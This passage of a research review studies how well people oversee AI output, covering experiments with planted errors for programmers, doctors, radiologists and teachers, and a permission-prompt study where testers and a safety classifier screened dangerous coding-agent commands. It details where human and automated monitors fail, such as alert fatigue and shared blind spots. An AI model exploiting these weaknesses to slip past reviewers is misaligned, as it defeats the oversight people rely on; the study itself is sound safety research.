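Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The catch rate then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Participants chose better checks in the second round and read the results better, though they did not check more often. In the first round, they overlooked revealing evidence in four of the 15 attempts that produced it. In the second round, they overlooked it in one of 20.

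The improvement looks encouraging next to the Milgram studies, where learning how others had behaved hardly changed people's view of themselves. Here people learned about their own failures, and their behaviour changed even though their average confidence barely did (4.17 in the first round, 4.09 in the second). But everyone saw their results, so the effects of feedback and practice can't be separated. Some participants had also worked out what kind of study they were in. One who had failed a task said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work don't usually suspect traps, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary conditions.

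The researchers also looked at whether a visible failure made people more alert to the next silent one. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible defect, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Alertness may fade after a single success, but the evidence is weak because only six people were in the group with a correct task in between. If alertness had merely faded, the catch rate should also have returned to about 39%, the rate for silent defects that came before the visible one, but it fell to 9%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, though chance probably accounts for part of it.

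#### What the participants said about checking

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much scrutiny. Most said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were rushed or the AI had been reliable. Some knew when they were cutting corners, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when busy they "might not even realize" they were doing it. A third said they started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

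One participant in the main experiment said the tasks felt low stakes and not worth much effort. Catch rates may therefore be higher when something depends on the result, though errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion went uncaught despite the high stakes. Skill also seems to matter. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

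### Knowing how well one can spot a failure

People need some idea of how well they can tell that an AI system is failing to predict how often they would stop it. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) measured both how well people could tell and how well they thought they could. They had 119 students play 30 rounds of a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three quarters of 40 recorded landings, 20 by an AI system and 20 by a human, and predicted whether each would succeed. The AI and the human each succeeded in 60% of their landings.

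Students who knew which pilot they were watching correctly called 54.2% of the AI's failures and 65.9% of the human's. The results were similar when they didn't know, so the gap was not simply due to prejudice for or against the AI. The AI flew strangely, tending to steer outside the flags and then slide across the ground towards the middle, while people usually steadied the ship above the target first.

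If the students had been able to abort a landing and had done so whenever they predicted a crash, they would have aborted 54% of the AI's crashes and 38% of its successful landings. They predicted the outcome of the AI's landings correctly about 59% of the time, slightly less than the 60% they would have scored by predicting success every time.

Afterwards the students estimated how many of their predictions had been right, with a small payment for a close guess. Their average estimate for the AI was very close to the truth, but they wrongly thought they had predicted the AI as well as they had predicted the human. This matters if an organisation assumes that an experienced supervisor of people will be equally good at supervising software.

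The better players did overestimate themselves. Students estimated their prediction accuracy about two points higher for every 10 percentage points their own landing rate was higher, but their predictions were no more accurate. Skill at a task may therefore make people more confident in their oversight without improving it. In the coding experiment, by contrast, more skilled programmers caught more defects. One possible reason is that checking code takes much the same knowledge as writing it, whereas knowing how to fly the ship one's own way is little help in judging a pilot that flies it quite differently.

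The students' estimates were accurate, but they had crashed about nine in ten practice landings and so had good reason to be modest. Reviewers who find their work easy may not be as accurate. The expected overconfidence was also absent in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), in which 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. Both those who had practised with AI and those who had practised without it predicted too low, by an average of half a question to almost one. They were estimating their ability and not whether they would intervene, but the results are a reason not to assume that people always overestimate themselves.

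Overconfidence can also lead people to reject AI advice they should accept. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic problems and AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A reviewer like this might correctly predict that they would override the AI often, but many of those overrides would be needless.

### Following a robot that has already failed

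All of these experiments took place on a screen, and participants had at most a small payment at stake. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes a fire emergency that Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged in a real building. Volunteers, mostly college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot performed badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it led some volunteers into the wrong room and went round in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

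The only forecast in this experiment came from the researchers, who had expected people not to follow a robot that had just performed poorly. Results from virtual experiments gave them good reason to expect this. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) describes an online simulation of an office fire in which 71% of participants followed a robot that had earlier guided them efficiently, but only 24% followed one that had taken a detour. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports that participants' stated trust fell by 53% after a robot performed poorly in a virtual maze, and that their stated trust closely matched whether they used the robot again.

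Based on the simulated fire, a planner would have expected about a quarter of people to follow a robot with a bad record, but all 13 people in the building did. Even with such a small group, a true rate below about 79% is unlikely. The simulation was a very poor forecast of behaviour in the building, although behaviour in a simulation is usually better evidence than a questionnaire.

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may make people more willing to hand responsibility to a machine. The Georgia Tech researchers thought the robot might have become an authority figure under time pressure. A more ordinary explanation is also possible, similar to Mixon's objection to Milgram. The volunteers were taking part in a university study, and they may have assumed that the researchers had put the robot in the smoke for them to follow and would not let them come to harm.

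In the main experiment, the robot pointed to an exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. The result therefore shows how readily people rely on a machine with a bad record, but it doesn't give a catch rate. The team also ran a few variations in which the robot's directions were plainly wrong. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in. These variations are the closest thing in the study to planted errors, but at most 16 of the 42 volunteers can have taken part in them.

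Robinette's team has not settled which of the explanations is right. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) lists people's prior attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and how human the robot looks as factors whose influence remains speculative. It proposes to study them in virtual reality because physical evacuations are hard to stage. Since earlier on-screen and physical experiments produced such different results, at least some of the virtual results will need to be checked in physical experiments.

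People sometimes defer to robots even in simulations. Lab Manager describes a study at the University of California, Merced, in which about two-thirds of people making simulated life-or-death decisions changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had told them that the robot's advice could be wrong, and it was random. In the simulated office fire, the message "This exit is closer" also persuaded many participants to follow a robot that had earlier taken a detour. The two exits were about equally far away, and participants didn't try to check.

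### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure the intervention gap directly with existing methods. They already plant AI errors and collect forecasts, but rarely do both in the same study. When Blanchard and colleagues tabulated studies of AI mistakes, they recorded how each study introduced the errors, what cues people received and what behaviour the researchers measured, but not what participants expected to do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes much of the remaining work on oversight as conceptual, so that work doesn't provide a measurement of the gap either.

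A good version of the experiment would recruit people who review AI output for a living, such as programmers who approve an agent's changes, and assign them at random to three groups:

| Group | What its members do | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | Predict how many errors they would catch | An average forecast |
| Review only | Review AI output with planted errors | A catch rate unaffected by the question |
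| Forecast, then review | Predict, then review some weeks later | A gap for each person |

Comparing the first two groups gives the population's gap between how often people say they would intervene and how often they do. Comparing the two groups that review shows how much forecasting changes behaviour. The last group also shows whether the people who expect to catch the most errors do catch the most, and therefore whether forecasts would be useful for choosing reviewers.

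People's forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded, as Mixon's rewritten descriptions of Milgram's experiment showed. To avoid this problem, researchers could show people the actual interface and a sample of the work, tell them that 10 of the next 200 outputs will contain an error, and ask how many of the 10 they would stop. They could also ask how many of the faulty outputs people would open and check, how many errors they would find, and how many they would act on. If the review software recorded the same steps, researchers could see where the forecasts went wrong. They should also ask people how many correct outputs they would reject.

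Most of the planted errors should be silent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of real incidents, found that in 114 of the 152 cases where people missed an error by a less autonomous system, the error was in finished output that looked correct. In one incident, a coding agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The planted errors should also vary in how hard they are to notice, because a single kind could produce almost any catch rate. In the coding tasks, catch rates ranged from 8% to 75%.

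Experiments should also vary the stakes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers, and those who could ask for it answered more accurately than they did without money at stake. If bonuses for catching errors raised the catch rate but didn't change people's forecasts, the gap would partly reflect effort that people expected to make but didn't find worthwhile. If bonuses changed nothing, the gap would more likely reflect people's limited ability to find errors.

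Detecting a gap of 40 points would take only a few dozen reviewers per group. The effect of asking for a forecast is much smaller, so it is harder to detect. The findings of Wood and colleagues suggest that asking might raise the catch rate from 24% to 33%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each reviewing group would need about 390 errors if every error were an independent test. The errors are not independent, because some reviewers are consistently better than others. A moderate allowance for this raises the number to about 1,100, or 110 reviewers with 10 errors each. If one output in 20 is wrong, each group has to review 22,000 outputs, which takes more than 700 hours at two minutes per output.

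Making errors more common would make the experiment cheaper, but it would also remove the long runs of correct output that make reviewers stop looking. A company whose reviewers already handle thousands of outputs a week could run the experiment for much less money by planting errors in their normal queue, if it intercepted the ones they missed.

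## Experiments with planted errors in medicine and teaching

Researchers have planted AI errors in the work of doctors and teachers and measured how much of the error got through. These experiments show what reviewers do, though some measure it only indirectly. The evidence on what reviewers say they would do is weaker. It consists of participants' opinions about the AI and a survey in which doctors described how they check its notes, rather than forecasts of their own behaviour.

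### Draft replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors use AI to answer the messages patients send through a clinic's website. More than 100 health systems use generative AI for this, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In the simulation, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 messages with AI-written draft replies, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

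In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four. Five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis. At most seven caught each of the other three errors, and the average implies that about seven did. The physicians were therefore about as likely to catch the misspelt medicine as the possible blood clot, and there is no sign that they caught dangerous errors more often.

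Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as evidence of careful review would wrongly credit these physicians with catching the error.

After the task, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe to use, 70% said they were accurate and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. At least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a faulty one. Subtracting 33% from 75% would not give the intervention gap, because 33% is a share of errors and 75% is a share of physicians. The safety question was also about the drafts, not the physicians' own checking. Some may have meant that the drafts are safe because a doctor reads them first, which would imply too much faith in that reading. Others may have been thinking of the 14 drafts that were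 fine.

Only 20 physicians took part, so the catch rates for individual errors are very uncertain. Seven catches out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 18% to 57%, and five out of 20 with a rate from 11% to 47%, so these results can't be used to rank the four errors by difficulty. The overall rate of one third is more certain because it comes from 80 chances to catch an error, which is enough to rule out a true rate of 90% for these errors. But catch rates varied widely between tasks in the coding experiment, so four different errors might have given a very different result.

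### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

An older experiment shows how strongly a wrong answer on the screen can affect specialists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast images that helps to decide what happens next. A system that supposedly used AI suggested a category for each. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group:

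| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate but may be slightly too low, because a radiologist who rejected the wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong category counts as incorrect. Dratsch told RSNA that the team had expected wrong suggestions to influence the radiologists, especially the less experienced ones, but was surprised that the suggestions affected even the very experienced. The researchers who staged the fire with the robot guide had also expected people to resist more than they did.

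Wrong advice may not account for the whole 60-point gap in the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy. The two columns cover different mammograms, and nobody read the 12 difficult ones without a suggestion, so some of the errors on those might have happened anyway.

A 2026 study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham did include a baseline without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The readers would have missed some of these cancers anyway, but the AI roughly doubled the number they missed.

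The AI's false alarms did not have this harmful effect. When the tool marked an area in a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared the case 39% of the time, compared with 21% unaided. They could apparently dismiss a wrong mark but were misled when the tool left a cancer unmarked. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on the unmarked cancers slightly less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These changes seem too small to explain the 32-point drop. Readers may also have looked at the cancer and taken the missing mark as a reason to think it harmless.

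However, false alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 63% of the time without seeing the AI's marks and 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. This is weak evidence that experience protects readers completely, because each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition. In Dratsch's experiment, experience protected radiologists only partially.

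### Why a diagnostic score is not a catch rate

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the physicians whose recommendations contained no planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 points.

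The 73% is a score across six cases, three with planted errors and three without, so it is not the share of errors that the physicians caught. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes how physicians earned points. For each case, they named up to three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Partly correct answers earned partial credit, and a physician who accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis could still earn points for sensible next steps. Even physicians who saw no planted errors lost 15% of the points.

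Some physicians may never have seen the errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial's second measure, how often the physician's top diagnosis was correct, allows a rough estimate of the catch rate. Physicians given flawed advice were correct 76.1% of the time, and the other group 90.5%. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the group given flawed advice was right in about 62% of the flawed ones. If, in addition, 30% of the physicians in that group never read the advice and did as well as the other group, those who did read it were right in about half of the flawed cases. Physicians who skipped the advice might well have done worse than the other group, in which case those who read it were right in more than half.

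The trial shows that the course was not enough, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*. It therefore can't support the claim, sometimes drawn from it, that training doesn't work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same research group, tests a behavioural nudge.

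### What doctors report about their own checking

The best recent self-reports come from *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025. Of these, 141 used an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the medical note. Among these users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the notes. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes, 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. About half described the errors as minor or insignificant, and 14% said they were significant to critical.

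These answers show how often doctors report intervening, but not what share of errors they believe they catch. A doctor who edits nearly every note may mostly be changing the wording, and one who rarely corrects anything may have an accurate scribe or may be missing its mistakes. Calculating a catch rate also requires the total number of errors, including those the doctor missed. Suppose a doctor finds errors in 20% of notes. If that doctor catches a third of the errors, as Biro's physicians did, 60% of the notes contain errors. If the doctor catches 90%, only about 22% do. The survey doesn't rule out either possibility.

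Doctors may catch a larger share of the errors in notes than in Biro's messages, because they were in the room and can compare the note with what the patient said. But the most common error in AI notes is omission, according to research cited in *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026). An omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong, so the doctor has to remember what should be there.

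In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who had seen AI-written notes in a simulated ward round expected to review, edit and approve every note. One said, "You need to go back and review everything before it can be used." Their forecast is about the first stage, looking, and doesn't cover how many errors they expected to find.

Nobody yet knows how far doctors' behaviour differs from these statements. Raka and colleagues write that the published evidence doesn't show whether clinicians are competent to review AI notes or whether they actually review them. They propose teaching this skill through simulated consultations, in which trainees correct notes with planted errors, rate their confidence in their own review, and then compare that rating with how many errors they caught. This would give both a self-report and a catch rate for each trainee.

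### Teachers and a plainly wrong grade

Doctors in these experiments usually had to find the error themselves. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers a checklist that exposed it. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, and the checklist marked each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect. The suggested grade was too harsh for teachers who saw four correct parts, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those who saw only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested grade to a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers what grade the work deserved.

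They measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Suggested grade | Average distance, colleague | Average distance, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance for harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22%. It had no significant effect on the distance for lenient grades.

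The AI label therefore matters, but most of the problem remains without it. Teachers left almost half of a harsh error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it. Sánchez describes a similar result for physicians: wrong advice reduced their accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Much of what looks like deference to AI may be a tendency to accept any answer that has already been given.

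After teachers reviewed lenient grades, the grades were still an average of 1.81 points away from the fair level. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, nevertheless writes that teachers returned them to that level. Teachers treated the AI's lenient grades much like a colleague's, and corrected neither very well.

These averages don't give a catch rate. An average distance of 1.59 could mean that 47% of teachers gave the fair grade and 53% left the 5 unchanged, or that every teacher gave about 6.4. Teachers could correct a grade partway, which isn't possible with a program that ignores refunds. This may be one reason they left so much of a visible error in place while the programmers fixed most of the defects they recognised. Some teachers may also have paid little attention to the checklist, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation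 to charity.

#### Why teachers let the harsh grade pass

Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers afterwards what they thought of whoever had suggested the grade. In their analysis, the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades, and its perceived responsibility accounts for about 47%. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. On this account, a strict grade makes the AI look competent, so teachers are reluctant to overrule it.

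That explanation is hard to reconcile with another finding: teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the grades were harsh or lenient. If they thought the AI was less able, they can't have deferred to it more because they thought it was better. Teachers also gave the ratings after grading, so they may have chosen them partly to justify what they had just done. The experiment gives good evidence that the direction of the error matters, but much weaker evidence about why.

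The teachers' general opinions of AI were a poor guide to their behaviour. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. Yet they did not correct the AI more than a colleague. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan. The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and the others are uncertain, but confidence with technology doesn't appear to have helped.

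### How the experimental setting affects the catch rate

Critics of these experiments have good reason to doubt that the results apply at work. Sánchez notes that Dratsch's AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings. These features don't all bias the catch rate in the same direction.

Compared with real practice, the lack of a real patient probably lowers the measured catch rate. People may take less care when nobody can be harmed, and doctors reviewing an invented case can't draw on what they know about the patient or phone to ask. But experiments also raise the rate by removing some of the obstacles to good checking. At work, doctors are interrupted and hurried, and other prompts, such as medication alerts, compete for their attention.

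Unrealistically frequent errors probably also make the catch rate too high. Errors affected 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch's main set and half of the recommendations given to Qazi's treatment group. A reviewer who meets that many errors has more chances to notice one and become suspicious. Sánchez is right that the high error rate also exaggerates the total harm, but it would do so even if the catch rate stayed the same. If reviewers catch a third of errors, they miss 20 per 100 outputs when the AI is wrong 30% of the time and two when it is wrong 3% of the time.

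One trial with a realistic error rate found little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists (2.3%), and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since in some of those cases they may have made the same mistake with or without the AI.

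Participants who expect errors look harder for them, which again makes the catch rate too high. The doctors in Qazi's study had just taken a course on evaluating AI, so they were likely to be on their guard. Dratsch's study began with ten correct suggestions, which had the opposite effect because they encouraged radiologists to trust the system. That lowers the catch rate compared with a study of wary participants, but people come to trust reliable systems at work in the same way.

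There is a further difference between planted and natural errors, which concerns where they occur. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used an AI system's own mistakes and did not tell participants in the invitation that there would be any. Forty-six physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened when the AI was wrong:

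| AI's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |

The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians reached the correct answer in 31 of those 92, or 34%. Biro's catch rate was almost the same on a very different task. The true catch rate may be higher, because some physicians may have rejected the AI's wrong answer but chosen a different wrong one. When the AI was right, the physicians gave a wrong final answer about 10% of the time, which is a rough measure of needless overrides.

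The physicians' first answers were right in 73% of the decisions where the AI was right but only 52% of those where it was wrong, so the AI and the physicians tended to fail on the same questions. When researchers plant errors in ordinary cases, this overlap is missing because reviewers often know the right answer. Catch rates in these experiments will therefore tend to be higher than for the errors that AI systems make on their own.

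Even physicians who began with the right answer often gave it up. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians who found no support for the AI's answer in its sources kept their own answer 23 times out of 25. Those who thought at least one passage supported the AI kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources experimentally, so they can't be certain that the passages changed anyone's mind. But the physicians who changed their answers had examined the evidence, as reviewers are supposed to, and had become more convinced of a wrong answer.

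## Experiments with planted errors in code review and agent permissions

Programmers check an AI system's work at two points. In *code review*, they read a finished change to a program before adding it to the shared code. They can spend an hour on it and can usually reverse a bad change later. A *permission prompt* comes earlier, when a coding agent is about to run a command, such as one that installs software or deletes a folder. The agent displays the command and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Some of these commands are irreversible, so the prompt may be the last chance to prevent damage, but users often answer it quickly, in the middle of other work.

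### What developers say about checking

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gives as its headline figure that 48% of developers always check AI-assisted code before committing it, which means saving it to the project's history. The figure comes from an October 2025 survey of 1,149 developers and counts only those who "completely agree" that they always check. Another 27% "somewhat agree", so they presumably check most of the time, and 14% disagree. Sonar also reports that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code to work correctly, because only 4% completely agreed that they did. Counting this strictly makes developers look both suspicious of AI code and careless about checking it, which suits a company that sells code-checking software.

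The best recent figures for agents come from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll of about 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. When asked whether they let agents complete tasks without intervening, 36% of respondents answered "never", an option that meant reviewing all output "before an agent makes any changes or accesses any files". Another 24% said they review most of the agent's work, and 6% said they let agents work for long periods on their own. Each option combines several habits, so a developer who reads every edit but lets the agent open files freely has no accurate answer to choose.

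Surveys have also found a lot of distrust of AI. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in AI's accuracy had fallen to 29%, from 40% in earlier years. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents to Stack Overflow's next survey use AI at work, but only 6.6% trust its output for many tasks, including important decisions. The Greek teachers also distrusted AI, but their distrust didn't make them better at correcting its grades.

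People who say they always review AI code may not mean that a person reads it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The amount of code to check is also growing. Developers told Sonar in 2025 that AI had generated or assisted with 42% of the code they committed. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, the figure is 65%, and 76% of developers say they can't verify AI code fast enough. Someone who truthfully reported a review habit in 2025 may no longer keep it now that there is more AI code to check.

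#### What "I reviewed it" can mean

The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, held in the summer of 2025, give a better idea of what developers do when they say they review. The 17 participants were experienced users of coding agents, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Both could completely agree with Sonar's statement about always checking, but the second would have had trouble spotting a mistake that only someone who knows Go would recognise.

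Much of the oversight they described happened before the agent started the task. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often with shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One of them ran the same prompt through two different agents and felt safer when the answers agreed.

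*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* defends these shortcuts as necessary because nobody has time to inspect everything an agent does. The lack of time seems real, but some shortcuts are riskier than others. Relying on tests works badly for the silent defects in the 36-person coding experiment, all of which passed the supplied tests. Some developers also said they had to review the whole change again whenever they asked for a fix, because the agent might have altered other parts. This extra work gives reviewers a reason to let small errors go.

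### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which measured what people do with permission prompts. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. In auto mode, it doesn't ask the user to approve each action. Instead, a separate automated check, called a classifier, allows or blocks the action.

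Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

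Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the tester and the classifier both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
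|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier caught alone and 76 points more than the testers caught alone.

The testers contributed so little partly because they did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the commands it missed instead of six, and chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time. The physicians in the dermatology experiment also tended to fail on the same questions as the AI. Here, some of the commands, or the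 situations in which they came up, may have made the danger harder for both people and software to detect. A human check will probably catch a smaller share of the commands a classifier misses than its overall catch rate suggests.

#### The decline over a session

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat, as alert fatigue would predict. If every tester had seen the command that late and 5% had refused it, there would have been about 53 refusals instead of 143. Anthropic says people make dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, so the overall refusal rate of 13.6% may overstate how often someone would refuse a dangerous command at the end of a working day.

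But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason people approved the command, because about 83% did so early on, before they had seen dozens of prompts. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. The size of the decline is also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If people who approve quickly also get through more prompts, the late group would have contained more careless testers from the start.

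### Does 13.6% hold outside the experiment?

Anthropic published the result in the article announcing auto mode as the new default for several of its plans, so it had an obvious interest in the comparison. However, an outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and the published counts include the classifier's failures. In a blog post that shares the announcement's title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people who must constantly click "OK" won't keep an agent safe, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

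The conflict of interest is a bigger problem for the classifier's 89% than for the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, but doesn't explain where the dangerous commands came from. If the commands were of those kinds, the test favored the classifier, and the 89% doesn't apply to other errors. A classifier like this one would probably allow a billing program that ignores refunds, because running the program destroys nothing. The testers had no such advantage, but the danger was supposed to be clear, which should have made refusing easier.

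The low stakes are the best reason to think that people do better in practice. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment. Some may have understood the command but assumed that the researchers wouldn't let it do any damage, much as Mixon thought Milgram's volunteers had trusted the experimenter. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It's hard to say which influence was stronger, but the stakes would need to have a very large effect to close the gap. If people were three times as likely to catch a harmful command in their own projects, they would still catch only 41%.

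Anthropic also doesn't report needless overrides for the testers or the classifier, so some of the 89% could come from indiscriminate blocking. At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were mistaken. The testers' rate of needless overrides would show whether they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused about 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one. A 13% refusal rate for ordinary prompts, the same as for the dangerous one, would suggest that they were hardly reading the prompts.

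#### Setting the result beside the surveys

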